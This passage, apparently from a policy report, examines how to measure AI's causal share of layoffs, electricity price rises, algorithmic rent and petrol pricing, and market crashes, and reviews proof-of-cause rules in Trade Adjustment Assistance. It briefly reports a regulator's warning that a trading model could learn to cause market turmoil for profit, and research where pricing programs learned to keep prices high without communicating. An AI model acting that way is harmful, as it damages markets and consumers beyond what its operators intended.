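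The odds that AI was the cause are far lower for rejected applicants. Suppose 400 graduates apply to a company that would have hired 40 of them, but AI leads it to hire only 35. Five of the 365 it rejects would have been hired without AI, but nobody can tell which five. Each has about a 1.4% chance of being one of them. A proportional payment on a $20,000 loss would be $274, which could easily be less than the cost of processing the claim.

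### What an employer's records could show

Better evidence about an employer can move the estimated chance that AI caused a particular worker's dismissal closer to zero or one. The most useful record may be the order in which the company chose people to dismiss. Suppose the support centre always dismisses its newest staff first. The 30 newest would have lost their jobs from the fall in demand alone, so AI made no difference to whether they were dismissed. The next 50 would have stayed without AI. A seniority list would therefore replace the 62.5% chance for everyone with a fairly confident answer for each person, provided the centre would have used the same order for a smaller cut.

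The people laid off may not be the ones whose work the software does. If software takes over a call centre's simple calls but several of the people who answered them have 20 years' service, the centre might move them to other work and dismiss newer specialists instead. Anyone who looked only at job titles would conclude that AI had not affected the specialists.

Task records help estimate how many job cuts AI caused. The centre's phone system records how many calls arrive and how many the software settles without a person. If weekly calls fell from 10,000 to 7,000 and each handler takes 100 a week, falling demand explains 30 of the 80 cuts, and the software is the most likely explanation for the other 50. The logs cannot show how many calls the software would have settled if volume had stayed at 10,000, so they support the but-for figure but lack some of the data needed for a Shapley calculation.

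Budgets record what managers expected before they had a reason to favour a particular explanation. A proposal to buy software usually estimates the savings, often in jobs. If the centre's proposal included removing 50 posts, the company would struggle to blame those cuts on a slump later. If a budget written before the purchase already included 80 cuts, the software looks more like an excuse. Budgets could also distinguish a case like Oracle's, where a company cuts staff to pay for AI, from one where AI takes over their work.

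The company's later hiring is also evidence. If calls return to 10,000 and the centre hires nobody, weak demand cannot explain why the posts are still empty. If it hires people for the same work, either weak demand caused the cuts or the software did not perform as hoped. The payments company Klarna said in 2024 that its AI assistant did the work of 700 customer-service agents, and in 2025 it began recruiting people for customer service again. Even when a company rehires, AI may have contributed to the original cuts, because the company may have wrongly believed that software would replace the people it dismissed.

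These records belong to the employer. A court can order a company to hand them over, but most displaced workers have no legal claim to bring. California's Labor Commissioner can examine an employer's books when investigating a missing notice. The developer may have its own logs of what the software did, which is another reason it matters that the enacted law dropped the duty to name the vendor. Evidence from rehiring also takes months or years to appear, longer than the 60 days officials had to decide a trade petition.

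## Whether AI's part in price rises and market crashes can be measured

Layoffs are hard to attribute to AI because employers hold the records and nobody can rerun the year without the software. Some markets are easier to study. If an auction sets its price by a published rule and the organiser keeps every offer, an analyst can remove one group of buyers' offers and calculate the price the remaining buyers would have paid.

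### Rerunning an electricity auction

PJM runs the electricity grid for 67 million people in 13 eastern and midwestern American states and Washington, DC. It also buys capacity, which is a power station's promise to be available in a later year, normally three years ahead. PJM forecasts the highest demand of that year and adds a reserve, aiming for no more than one shortage in ten years. It accepts the cheapest offers first, and every seller receives the same price.

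Small changes in demand can change that price a lot. Suppose power stations offer 100 megawatts (MW) at $20 per MW per day, another 30 MW at $50 and a last 20 MW at $300. If customers need 125 MW, the price is $50 and the bill is $6,250 a day. If a data centre adds 10 MW, PJM has to accept the most expensive offer, which sets the price for all 135 MW, and the bill rises to $40,500. The data centre uses 7% of the capacity, but adding it accounts for 85% of the bill. Monitoring Analytics' *Analysis of the 2025/2026 RPM Base Residual Auction Part B* (2024) explains that high prices do little to reduce demand because PJM's rules oblige electricity suppliers to buy their share whatever it costs.

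Monitoring Analytics, the independent company that watches PJM's markets for abuses, has access to the offers, so it can remove data centres from the demand forecast, keep everything else the same and recalculate the bill. This is a but-for test, and its *2025 State of the Market Report for PJM* (2026) states that "but for data center growth", the recent auctions would not have produced such high prices. Its *Market Monitor Report* (2026) adds the latest auction, held in the summer.

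| Year the capacity is for | Price per MW per day | Total bill | Due to data centres | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | $14.7 billion | $9.3 billion | 64% |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 | $16.1 billion | $7.3 billion | 45% |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 | $16.4 billion | $6.5 billion | 40% |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 | $16.4 billion | $6.3 billion | 38% |
| All four | | $63.6 billion | $29.4 billion | 46% |

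The price for 2024/25 was $28.92. Other customers do not pay all of the $29.4 billion, since data centres pay for their own capacity too. Power Magazine also reports PJM's caution that the $16.4 billion overstates what customers pay, because some suppliers own power stations or have fixed contracts.

Data centres' share of the bill fell over the four auctions, although their part of the demand forecast rose from 7,927 MW to 21,470 MW. One reason is a price cap, which PJM agreed with Pennsylvania's governor after the first auction. Once the price reaches the cap, more data centres cannot raise it. According to Monitoring Analytics, the 2027/28 auction would have cost $26.3 billion without the cap, and $9.9 billion with the cap but without data centres. If the cap would not have changed that lower bill, data centres would have added about $16 billion in an uncapped auction, instead of the $6.5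 billion they added with the cap.

Capacity is only one part of the price of electricity. In the first half of 2026, a megawatt-hour cost $114.50 wholesale, up from $76.16 a year earlier. Monitoring Analytics calculates that it would have cost $103.40 without data centres' effect on the capacity auctions. The price of the energy itself rose by $23.47, and the calculation leaves out any effect data centres had on that price or on the cost of transmission (Utility Dive, 2026). Monitoring Analytics also breaks down energy prices by the costs of the power stations that set them, and it attributed $9.94 of the $16.99 rise in 2025 to fuel and other supplies. But this breakdown doesn't explain why PJM needed such expensive power stations, and data centres may be the reason.

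### Objections to the electricity figures

PJM (2024) objected to the choice of scenarios in the monitor's first reruns, which tested PJM's own auction rules, but did not dispute the arithmetic. PJM calculated that the 2025/26 auction would have cost $20.8 billion instead of $14.7 billion under changes that the monitor, Monitoring Analytics, had recommended a year earlier. The monitor's new scenarios gave $6.7 billion to $12.0 billion. Both sides could rerun the auction and still disagree about which alternative mattered.

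There were other causes. PJM (2024) listed fewer offers from power stations, a higher forecast of peak demand, a larger reserve and new rules for rating each station's reliability. Together these cut the surplus of offered capacity over what PJM needed from over 16,000 MW to under 1,000 MW in a year. Growth in demand since then has come mostly from data centres, which accounted for nearly 5,100 MW of the 5,250 MW rise in forecast peak demand before the 2027/28 auction (PJM, 2025). But prices would have risen less if developers could have built power stations as quickly as demand grew. PJM's *2027/2028 Shortfall Paper* cites supply-chain problems as well as data centres, and a New Jersey report, *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026), identifies obstacles outside the market that slow new supply.

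The reruns show that these causes overlap. Monitoring Analytics found that three of PJM's rules added $7.6 billion to the 2025/26 bill. One let owners of wind, solar and storage keep capacity out of the auction. Another excluded two power stations near Baltimore that PJM was relying on to keep the grid stable, and the third rated gas plants on their summer output although most of the risk was in winter. Data centres added $9.3 billion to the same bill. Together the two figures come to about $17 billion, more than the $14.7 billion cost of the whole auction. As at the support centre, part of the loss needed both causes, so both figures include it.

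At the support centre, dividing the loss required guesses about what each cause would have done alone. For the auction, one more rerun would be enough, with both the data centres and the three rules removed. If that rerun gave a bill of $3 billion, data centres would have added $4.1 billion on their own and $9.3 billion on top of the rules. Their Shapley value would be the average of the two, $6.7 billion, and the rules' would be $5.0 billion.

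A harder objection is that the reruns hold offers fixed. Monitoring Analytics itself expects owners to close power stations that cannot sell their capacity. Without data centres, prices might have stayed near $29, some stations would have closed, and the next auction would have had less spare capacity than the rerun assumes. The method is therefore most reliable for a single auction, and the four-year total probably overstates data centres' effect. In its 2025 report on the first of these auctions, summarised by the American Public Power Association, the monitor accepts that demand would have kept growing without data centres, but more slowly.

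In *Full of Cold Air*, Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) blame PJM instead. They spent six months reconstructing the model PJM uses to decide how much capacity it needs, and they estimate that its errors cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, sells the reconstruction to clients of its energy research. Their claim and the monitor's can both be true, because an error that overstates the need for capacity costs far more when data centres have already used up the spare supply.

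About $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion in the 2027/28 auction was for data centres that developers had yet to build, according to Utility Dive. Customers' bills rise whether or not those centres ever open, and the immediate cause is PJM's forecast of demand. Some employers may likewise have stopped hiring juniors because of what they expected AI to do.

Finally, the reruns remove all data centres, including those that stream films, store company files and process payments, so they do not isolate AI's effect. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated in 2024 that servers built for AI used a little over 40 of the 176 terawatt-hours that American data centres consumed in 2023. AI's share of new data centres is probably much higher, but PJM's auction data do not show it.

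Knowing exactly how many megawatts AI uses would not be enough to determine its share of the bill. The 2027/28 auction fell about 6,500 MW short of PJM's target, and the price hit the cap. If AI accounted for 6,000 MW of the 17,071 MW of forecast data-centre demand, removing AI alone would still have left PJM short, and the price would have stayed at or near the cap. AI's but-for effect would be close to zero, although removing all the data centres would have saved $6.5 billion.

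Monitoring Analytics would avoid these calculations by buying data centres' capacity in a separate auction, in which each centre signs a contract with a new power station and bears the cost if its plans change. The centres would be charged directly, so it would not matter how much of their demand came from AI. Google, Meta, Microsoft and others promised at the White House in March 2026 to protect households from such costs. Joseph Bowring, who runs Monitoring Analytics, told Utility Dive that a separate auction is the only way to keep that promise (*Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs*, 2026). In November, Monitoring Analytics and state consumer advocates asked PJM to postpone its December auction until it had taken data centres out of the forecast (Howland, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*, 2026).

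### Software that recommends rents

Many large landlords use software that recommends a rent for each flat. The best-known seller, RealPage, combined private data from competing landlords, which raised the question of whether its customers were in effect setting rents together. Economists studying rents have to model how landlords would have behaved without the software, because flats are not auctioned under a published rule.

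Suppose a landlord has 100 tenants, each of whom brings in $600 a month above costs. Raising the rent by $30 makes five of them leave. The landlord gains 95 × $30 = $2,850 and loses 5 × $600 = $3,000, for a net loss of $150. But if two of the five move to another landlord's building that uses the same software, the two landlords together recover $1,200 and come out $1,050 ahead. Software that optimized for their joint profit would recommend the increase.

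Calder-Wang and Kim (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, tested whether American landlords using the same pricing software set rents independently or jointly from 2005 to 2019. They collected data on which property managers had adopted the software and estimated how readily tenants move when rents rise. They then calculated the rents landlords would charge if each maximised its own profit, and the rents they would charge if users of the same software maximised their joint profit. The data fitted the joint-profit model better. The implied extra charge was about $25 a month on each of some 4.2 million flats, or about $1.3 billion a year.

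In December 2024 the White House Council of Economic Advisers built on this work and reached an estimate about three times as large. It estimated that the software cost tenants in affected buildings an average of $70 a month in 2023, or $3.8 billion in total. Such a difference is not surprising, because nobody can observe what rents would have been without the software. The estimates depend on how many landlords use the software in each city, how easily tenants can move elsewhere, and the assumption that landlords follow its recommendations, which they sometimes override.

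Rents in these buildings could also have risen for other reasons. Landlords who buy the software tend to own newer buildings in growing cities, and RealPage blamed high rents on a shortage of housing. Calder-Wang and Kim also found that users raised rents faster than other landlords in good times and cut them faster in bad ones, which is lawful. Comparing users' rents with what they would have charged without the software would capture this effect as well as any coordination. A court would instead need to compare them with landlords whose software relied only on public data, much as Judge Chhabria wanted to compare Llama with a model trained without copyrighted books.

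No court has made that comparison in the RealPage cases, because the main defendants settled. The US Justice Department and several states sued the company in August 2024 and later added some of the largest landlords as defendants. In November 2025 RealPage agreed to stop using competitors' recent private data in its recommendations and to accept a monitor, without paying a fine or admitting wrongdoing. By then, more than two dozen landlords had agreed to pay over $141 million to settle a separate suit by tenants. That is less than 4% of the White House estimate for 2023 alone, or about $31 for each flat. The sum reflects the risks of a trial as well as the rents, so it can't be used to estimate the overcharge.

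### Petrol stations that adopted pricing software

Since 2013, German petrol stations have had to report every price change to the competition authority within minutes. Researchers can therefore see the prices at more than 14,000 stations, but they cannot tell which prices a computer sets.

In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2020, published in revised form in 2024), Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu inferred which German petrol stations had adopted pricing software from how the stations set prices. The software became widely available in Germany in 2017. They counted a station as an adopter if it suddenly began to change its prices more often, by smaller amounts and in quicker response to its rivals. But a station might have adopted the software because of something local, such as a new housing estate nearby, that would have raised its margins anyway. To address this, they used adoption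 by the rest of a station's brand to predict whether that station would adopt, because a decision at head office affects the station's chance of getting the software but has little to do with local conditions.

Stations with no nearby competitor gained nothing from adopting the software, which counts against the idea that it simply predicts demand better. In places with exactly two stations, margins did not change when only one adopted it, but when both did, margins rose by about 28% in the 2020 version of the paper, or a little over two cents on a margin of eight cents a litre. The rise began about a year after the second station adopted. That delay fits software that gradually learns that undercutting a rival starts a price war, though the researchers could not examine the software.

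When margins rise only if two rival stations both adopt pricing programs, each program is a but-for cause of the entire rise, because removing either one would bring margins back down. The Shapley value attributes half of the rise to each program. An estimate from a single station whose rival had not adopted one would show no effect, and a regulator who judged each installation on that evidence would approve both.

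The weak point is the guess about which stations adopted the software. A brand's head office might introduce software and a new pricing policy together, and the records would look the same. The software sellers' customer lists would show which stations had adopted it. The programs could also be tested directly. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello, 2020) describes an experiment in which simple learning programs competed thousands of times in a simulated market. The programs came to charge more than competitors normally would, without exchanging messages. When one was forced to cut its price, the other responded by cutting its own, and then both gradually raised prices again. A competition authority could run the same test on the programs German stations use, but it would first need the power to obtain them.

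### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of American shares, already down more than 300 points, lost about 600 more in five minutes, then recovered most of that loss within twenty minutes. More than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier, some at a cent a share, and the exchanges later cancelled them. The trading programs involved followed fairly simple rules and were not AI in the current sense, but the episode is still the best test of whether complete trading records are enough to establish what caused a crash.

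The two American market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, published their findings that September. They put most weight on one investment fund's order to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, that track the S&P 500 share index. The fund's program aimed to sell contracts equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of these contracts, then resold them to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings.

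Computers passing the same contracts back and forth made the fund's program sell faster, because the program sold 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute. If this trading raised the volume from 100,000 contracts a minute to 200,000, the program would sell 18,000 in the next minute instead of 9,000, although nobody new wanted to buy. An earlier sale of the same size by the fund had taken more than five hours, and this one took about twenty minutes. The fall ended after the exchange paused trading in the contract for five seconds.

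CME, which runs that exchange, disagreed with the regulators. It pointed out that the fund's sales were a small part of that day's trading and that the program sold more than half of the contracts after prices had begun to recover.

Kirilenko, Kyle, Samadi and Tuzun (2017), in *The Flash Crash*, studied the trades of all 15,422 accounts that dealt in the contract that day. They sorted the accounts by behaviour and found 16 high-frequency traders, who traded no differently when prices collapsed than they had on the three days before. Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that the high-frequency traders had not triggered the crash. But traders who behave as usual can still be part of the cause. The fund's order might have done little harm without them, in which case their ordinary trading was one of the conditions that together produced the crash, and it passes the NESS test.

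In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader whom the regulators' 2010 report had not mentioned. He had used a program to place large sell orders that he meant to cancel, so that other traders would expect prices to fall. On the day of the crash his orders made up between 20% and 29% of all sell orders in that market, and the CFTC alleged that they had contributed to the crash. Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016 to fraud and to spoofing, which is placing orders one intends to cancel, and was sentenced in 2020 to a year's home detention. Neither conviction required proof that he had caused the crash, and he had switched his program off a few minutes before the steepest fall. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin examined orders as well as trades in *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction* (2017) and thought it highly unlikely that Sarao's orders had caused the crash.

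Complete records of trades were not enough for two reasons. Sarao cancelled most of his orders, and the cancelled orders hardly appear in a list of completed trades. The larger problem is that records show what traders did, not what they would have done in other circumstances. In PJM's auction, each power station states the price at which it will sell before it knows the result, so the monitor can rerun the auction with the same offers and lower demand. In the futures market, each program reacts to the most recent trades, so without the fund's order, every later order might have been different. An analyst would need the programs that placed those orders to find out how.

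### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a large American share-trading firm, lost more than $460 million on the morning of 1 August 2012. Investigators established the cause with very little dispute. The firm had installed new software on seven of its eight order-routing servers, but a technician had forgotten the eighth. The new software reused a setting that had once switched on a program called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. When the market opened, the eighth server started running Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it no longer registered when customers' orders were complete.

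According to the SEC's order of October 2013, the server made four million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes while handling 212 customer orders. Knight's staff made matters worse by removing the new software from the seven working servers, which then began to run Power Peg too. None of this would have happened if the new software had been installed on every server, and anyone with the code could confirm this by running the same 212 orders through a correctly updated server.

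Knight's own loss was easy to attribute because it arose inside one firm, from a program whose output depended only on its inputs. The harm to other traders is less clear. In 37 of the stocks, Knight did more than half of the trading while prices moved by over 10%. The SEC wrote that Knight's trades "contributed" to such moves, but it did not calculate how far prices would have moved without them. It fined Knight $12 million for inadequate controls, which required proof that the controls were inadequate but not that other people had lost money.

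### Trading with AI

A future crash involving AI could combine the difficulties of both cases, with a fault inside one model and reactions from many others. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in April 2025 that firms relying on similar models might take the same positions and then sell together. It also said that a trading model could learn that turmoil is profitable and act to cause it, without its managers intending this. To prove that a model had done so, investigators would have to examine what it had learned as well as the trading records.

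Regulators do not yet collect that kind of evidence. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators internationally, reported in October 2025 that most authorities were at an early stage in monitoring how financial firms use AI and lacked data and common definitions. In March 2025 the International Organization of Securities Commissions, whose members supervise stock markets, published a survey of AI's risks that discussed firms' dependence on a few suppliers and the difficulty of explaining models' results. In January 2026 a British parliamentary committee criticised the country's financial regulators for waiting to see what happened and urged them to run AI-specific stress tests.

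Existing rules require some of the records needed to measure AI's part. European trading firms must identify the program responsible for each investment decision and each order, and keep the records for five years. An identifier shows which program placed an order, but not which version of a model it was using or why the model chose that order. The EU's AI Act will require automatic logs for systems it classes as high-risk, but trading systems are not on the list. After the 2010 flash crash, the SEC ordered exchanges and brokers to build a database of every order in American shares and options. The database omits futures, the market where, according to regulators, the crash began. In 2025 the SEC excused brokers from supplying customers' names, addresses and years of birth, to protect their privacy, so an investigator now needs another step to connect an order to a person.

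### Agreeing on the rerun in advance

To determine what caused a crash, investigators would need a record of every order, including cancelled ones, with precise times. They would also need each firm's model as it was that day, with its instructions and the data it received. They could then replay the day in a simulated market, leaving out one firm's model each time and letting the others react to the new prices.

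Many AI models can give a different answer each time they are asked the same question, so a single replay of the trading day would prove little. Suppose investigators replay the day 100 times with the AI models and prices crash in 60 of the replays. They then replay it 100 times without the models, and prices crash in 15. By the formula for the odds in one worker's case, the chance that the AI models caused the real crash is (60 − 15)/60, or 75%. The people who traded that day are harder to simulate than the models, and a defendant would dispute the assumptions made about them.

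Analysts therefore have to choose the method before anyone knows who will be blamed. Monitoring Analytics and PJM argue after each auction about which scenarios count. They could agree beforehand on a list of causes and rerun the auction for every combination of them. Three causes need eight runs and four need sixteen, which is little work because a computer clears the auction. Publishing all the results would let readers calculate the but-for effects, the Shapley value or any other division themselves.

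A regulator could apply the same process to the software landlords and petrol stations use if it held the programs and their data. Firms will object that their models are trade secrets, but PJM's power stations also want to keep their offers confidential, and they already give those offers to a monitor that publishes the totals.

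## What proof-of-cause rules have done in practice

An office that pays laid-off workers lacks the time and cooperation needed to replay an auction or a day's trading. American officials nonetheless ruled on the causes of job losses for sixty years under Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), the programme for workers displaced by foreign trade. Their task was easier than judging AI's role would be, because they could look up imports in customs records. If a proof-of-cause rule worked badly for trade, it would probably work worse for AI.

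### Approval rates

In the programme's first six years, workers filed 26 petitions and officials refused all of them. Leibenluft blames wording that Congress had tightened during negotiations, a tariff commission that interpreted it even more strictly, and presidents who did little about it. In November 1969 the commission began approving petitions under the same law by interpreting it more generously.

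After Congress loosened the test in 1974, officials certified 1.3 million workers between 1975 and 1981, nearly 700,000 of them in 1980. Many of the workers certified in 1980 were car workers, although the International Trade Commission refused to protect American carmakers that year under its stricter test.

Officials approved 65% of claims in the late 1970s and 81% in 1980, but fewer than 15% in 1981 and 1982. Ronald Reagan wanted to end the programme. Congress agreed only to cut the payments, but his administration could also judge claims more strictly. Spending fell from about $1.6 billion in 1980 to $103 million in 1982. American imports were about as large in both years, so trade cannot explain a drop of that size. A vague test of cause gives officials so much discretion that a government can nearly close a programme without repealing it. Far fewer workers applied afterwards, and one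 expert suggested that many wrongly believed the programme had been abolished.

Evaluations from those years gave some support to critics of the loose test, finding that workers who qualified were more likely than other displaced workers to be called back to their old jobs, and were not out of work for longer. But the programme had also been criticised under the strict test. Union leaders in the 1970s called it "burial insurance", and the main union federation, the AFL-CIO, opposed it for a time.

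### Waiting times and coverage

In 2002 Congress cut the deadline for deciding a Trade Adjustment Assistance petition from 60 days to 40 (D'Amico, Dunham and colleagues, 2009, *Initial Implementation of the Trade Act of 2002*). Decisions still took an average of 61 days in 2021, according to Andrew Stettner of the Century Foundation, which had earlier reported an average of 100. The count starts only when somebody files a petition, which may be long after the layoff. D'Amico and Schochet (2012), in *The Evaluation of the Trade Adjustment Assistance Program*, found that participation did not peak until the third quarter after people first claimed unemployment benefits, by which time Florida's benefits would have run out.

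Hyman (2018), in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, counted petitions covering about 8.2 million workers between 1974 and 2016. Officials approved about 63% of those workers and refused the other 3 million or so. Nobody knows how many of the 3 million had lost their jobs to trade, because there is no better record to check the officials' decisions against.

Many displaced workers never appeared in a petition. Leibenluft cites an estimate by Autor, Dorn and Hanson that Chinese imports eliminated as many as 2 million jobs in the early to mid-2000s. From 2004 to 2006, TAA covered about 130,000 workers a year, and fewer than 50,000 a year entered training. Spread evenly over seven years, 2 million jobs is about 290,000 a year, so the programme would have covered at most 45% of them. The real share would be lower, because some certified workers had lost their jobs to imports from other countries.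 But estimates of this size usually include jobs at local shops, and no trade official could have certified the workers who lost those jobs.

Some other figures that critics quote are weaker evidence. Stettner pointed out that manufacturing lost 582,000 jobs in 2020 while the number of certified workers rose by only 22,000. *Why U.S. Policymakers Should Renew TAA (For Everyone)* (2022), from the Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank, estimates that the factory workers certified in 2021 made up about 6% of manufacturing layoffs. Both comparisons count everyone who lost a job for any reason, and in 2020 the main reason was the pandemic, so an accurate test would have refused most of those people.

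Workers faced other barriers besides proving cause. D'Amico and Schochet found that only about half of the workers eligible for TAA received any significant help from it. Some eligible people would also go without help under a programme open to everyone, as they do with unemployment insurance. Lawmakers also excluded some workers through the eligibility rules. According to the U.S. Department of Labor, about 23,000 factory workers lost eligibility when an older version of the rules returned in July 2021, because their jobs had moved to countries without an American free-trade agreement, such as China. Workers whose plants moved to Mexico could still qualify.

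### How much depended on the investigator

The Labor Department assigned petitions mostly according to how busy each investigator was, and partly by experience with an industry. Some investigators approved far more petitions than others. Hyman compared workers whose cases went to lenient investigators with workers from the same industry whose cases went to strict ones, after allowing for each investigator's experience. An investigator's leniency was almost unrelated to the worker's earlier pay, age or education, so the assignment was close to random.

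An investigator whose overall approval rate was 10 percentage points higher was about 6 points more likely to approve a given petition. Two investigators whose rates were 30 points apart would decide about 18 of every 100 similar petitions differently. About 80% of workers had investigators who approved between 20% and 80% of cases, which Hyman takes as a sign that most petitions were hard to judge.

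Workers with equally good cases got different answers, perhaps because investigators disagreed about how large a contribution counts as important, or because some looked harder for evidence. Stricter guidance could make the answers more uniform, but it would impose one person's reading of "importantly" on everyone.

Companies' petitions also succeeded about 22 percentage points more often than those from state career centres, other things being equal. That may be because a company has its own sales figures and little reason to hide that imports have hurt it. New York's unticked boxes suggest that employers would be less helpful about AI.

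### Whether the aid helped

Mathematica's evaluation of Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) has been the main evidence against the programme. It estimated a net cost to society of $53,802 per participant, and the Heritage Foundation's *Trade Adjustment Assistance* cites it in urging Congress to let TAA lapse. For the evaluation, Schochet, D'Amico and colleagues (2012), in *Estimated Impacts for Participants in the Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) Program*, matched participants who had lost their jobs in 2005 and 2006 with similar factory workers from the same areas who were not eligible. They could not refuse aid at random because eligible workers had a right to it.

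Participants in Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) fell well behind in the first two years, when many were in training. In the fourth year they earned $3,300 less than the full comparison group of people who had claimed unemployment benefits, but about the same as those who had used up their benefits. The U.S. Department of Labor's *The Benefits and Costs of the Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) Program* (2013) attributes the net cost to the long time participants spent out of work and their lower pay when they returned. D'Amico and Schochet calculated that participants would come out ahead only if they earned at least $2,124 a year more than the full comparison group from the fifth year until retirement.

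Hyman estimated that approval raised workers' earnings by about $50,000 over ten years. This is closer to Mathematica's result than the headline figures make it appear, because Mathematica's $53,802 is a net figure that includes the programme's costs, while Hyman's $50,000 counts only earnings. After subtracting costs, Hyman found a return to society of between 0% and 9.1% a year, depending on how much the taxes that fund the programme damage the economy.

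The choice of comparison group explains part of the remaining difference. When Hyman simply compared approved with refused workers, the approved ones earned $964 a year less. Their industries were more exposed to imports, so many would have done worse with or without aid. Hyman avoided this problem by comparing workers according to their investigator's leniency, and the estimated effect of aid became strongly positive. Mathematica's researchers matched people on age, education, past pay and many other characteristics, but acknowledged that unobserved differences might remain.

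Mathematica's shorter follow-up also matters because about half of its trainees finished after the recession had begun. The evaluations also covered different people. Hyman's result applies to borderline cases, where the choice of investigator decided the outcome. Mathematica's applies to all participants, about half of whom received income support without TAA-funded training and did worse than the trainees.

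The gain Hyman found may be overstated. The $50,000 is an average over all approved workers. If only half of them used the aid, each user would have gained about $100,000 on average, which is a lot for people who had been earning about $27,000 a year. The yearly gains had also disappeared after ten years, except in states where training lasted longer.

Hyman also found that the gains did not differ significantly between industries that were highly exposed to trade and industries that were not. If that is right, establishing why people had lost their jobs did not show officials whom aid would help most.

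### Refused claims and votes

Refusing claims can do political damage. Margalit linked refused claims to heavier losses for the governing party in 2004, and checked that this was not because officials refused more claims in places that already leaned Democratic. According to Leibenluft, Sung Eun Kim and Krzysztof Pelc found that, over 25 years, counties with more successful TAA petitions were less likely to ask for protection from imports, while refused petitions had no such effect. Melinda Ritchie and Hye Young You found that Donald Trump did slightly worse in 2016 in counties with higher approval rates.

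These comparisons are between counties that differ in other ways. They still matter to the cost-benefit calculation, because D'Amico and Schochet concluded that TAA would have been worth its cost if it had made free-trade laws even modestly easier to pass. An AI programme meant to reduce opposition to new technology would do little to reduce it among the people it turned away.

### Errors of inclusion and exclusion

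Suppose employers lay off 10,000 people, of whom AI displaced 2,000, and each person who qualifies receives $10,000. If a test identifies 60% of the AI cases and wrongly admits 10% of the others, 1,200 people displaced by AI qualify, and so do 800 people who lost their jobs for other reasons. The total of 2,000 payments matches the number of people AI displaced, but 800 of those people receive nothing. The table compares this test with a stricter one, a looser one and no test.

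| Rule | AI-displaced people paid | Other people paid | AI-displaced people missed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 20%, wrongly admits 1% | 400 | 80 | 1,600 | $4.8 million |
| Catches 60%, wrongly admits 10% | 1,200 | 800 | 800 | $20 million |
| Catches 90%, wrongly admits 40% | 1,800 | 3,200 | 200 | $50 million |
| Pays everyone | 2,000 | 8,000 | 0 | $100 million |

Officials can move between the first three rows by changing how much proof they demand, but this reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other, so they need better evidence to reduce both.

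Moving from the 60% test to paying everyone costs another $80 million and reaches 800 more AI-displaced people, or $100,000 for each. That is poor value if the only goal is to help people displaced by AI, but it may be worthwhile to someone who thinks the other 7,200 people also need help. PPI correctly adds that dropping the test would save the cost of investigations, but this doesn't settle the question, because the 10,000 investigations would have to cost $8,000 each to offset the extra $80 million.

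PPI estimated that opening TAA to everyone would raise its budget from $634 million to roughly $6 billion a year, assuming at most a million people used it. The estimate may be too low, because PPI's own figures for the long-term unemployed range from 1.2 million to 3 million.

The test's accuracy also depends on how common AI displacement is. If AI had displaced only 500 of the 10,000, the 60% test would pay 300 of them and 950 other people, so about three in four payments would be mistakes. If AI had displaced 8,000, only 200 of the 5,000 payments would be mistakes, but the test would miss 3,200 displaced people while screening out 1,800 others. A test of cause therefore makes a larger share of its payments by mistake when AI layoffs are rare, and there are fewer people for it to screen out when they are common.

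### Presumptions in place of proof

Under a legal presumption, a claimant proves a few simpler facts, and the law then treats the cause as established unless someone disproves it. Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) had a version of this until mid-2021, when workers at a firm named in an International Trade Commission finding of injury from imports could no longer qualify based on that finding.

Coal dust and smoking both damage the lungs, and doctors often cannot tell which one disabled a miner. If a miner worked underground for at least 15 years and has a totally disabling lung condition, American law presumes that the cause is black lung, a disease caused by coal dust. The mining company can rebut this by showing, for instance, that black lung played no part in the disability, so the law usually favours the miner when the causes are mixed.

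Congress adopted that rule in 1972, withdrew it for claims filed from 1982 on, and restored it in 2010. Before the withdrawal, government auditors reported that more than four in five of the awards they sampled lacked adequate medical evidence. A trust fund, financed by a tax on coal, pays benefits when no company can be held responsible. In 2018 the auditors warned that the fund's debt could pass $15 billion by 2050, partly because of shrinking coal production and a planned cut in that tax.

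The National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program, which Congress created in 1986, uses a table of vaccines, injuries and time limits. If somebody has a severe allergic reaction within four hours of a tetanus vaccination, the law presumes that the vaccine caused it. People whose injuries are not in the table must prove that a vaccine caused them. Manufacturers pay a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents, and the programme has paid out more than $5 billion. In 2017 officials added shoulder injuries from badly placed injections to the table, and these soon accounted for about half of new claims.

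An AI table might list high-risk occupations instead of injuries, as Leibenluft suggests. Suppose the listed occupations include 1,500 of the 2,000 people whom AI displaced and 1,500 of the other 8,000. The programme would pay 3,000 people, half of them in error, and miss 500 whom AI displaced. It would make more mistaken payments than the 60% test but miss fewer people. Because officials would only have to check a job title, they could pay people within days, and two officials would reach the same answer.

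Stettner supports a related idea, which Senator Max Baucus first proposed in 2007. Officials could temporarily certify a whole industry once they had certified three groups of its workers within 180 days. If this rule applied to AI, a fourth petition from a support centre would not need an investigation after three had succeeded, but the results of the first three would still depend on who investigated them.

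Presumptions work best when the general link between cause and harm is well established. Doctors can see black lung on an X-ray, and an allergic reaction within hours of an injection has few other explanations. A layoff caused by software looks like any other layoff, so a table of presumptions for AI would rest almost entirely on its list of occupations. That list might come from exposure scores, but the number of jobs above a cutoff would vary widely depending on which AI model assigned the scores.

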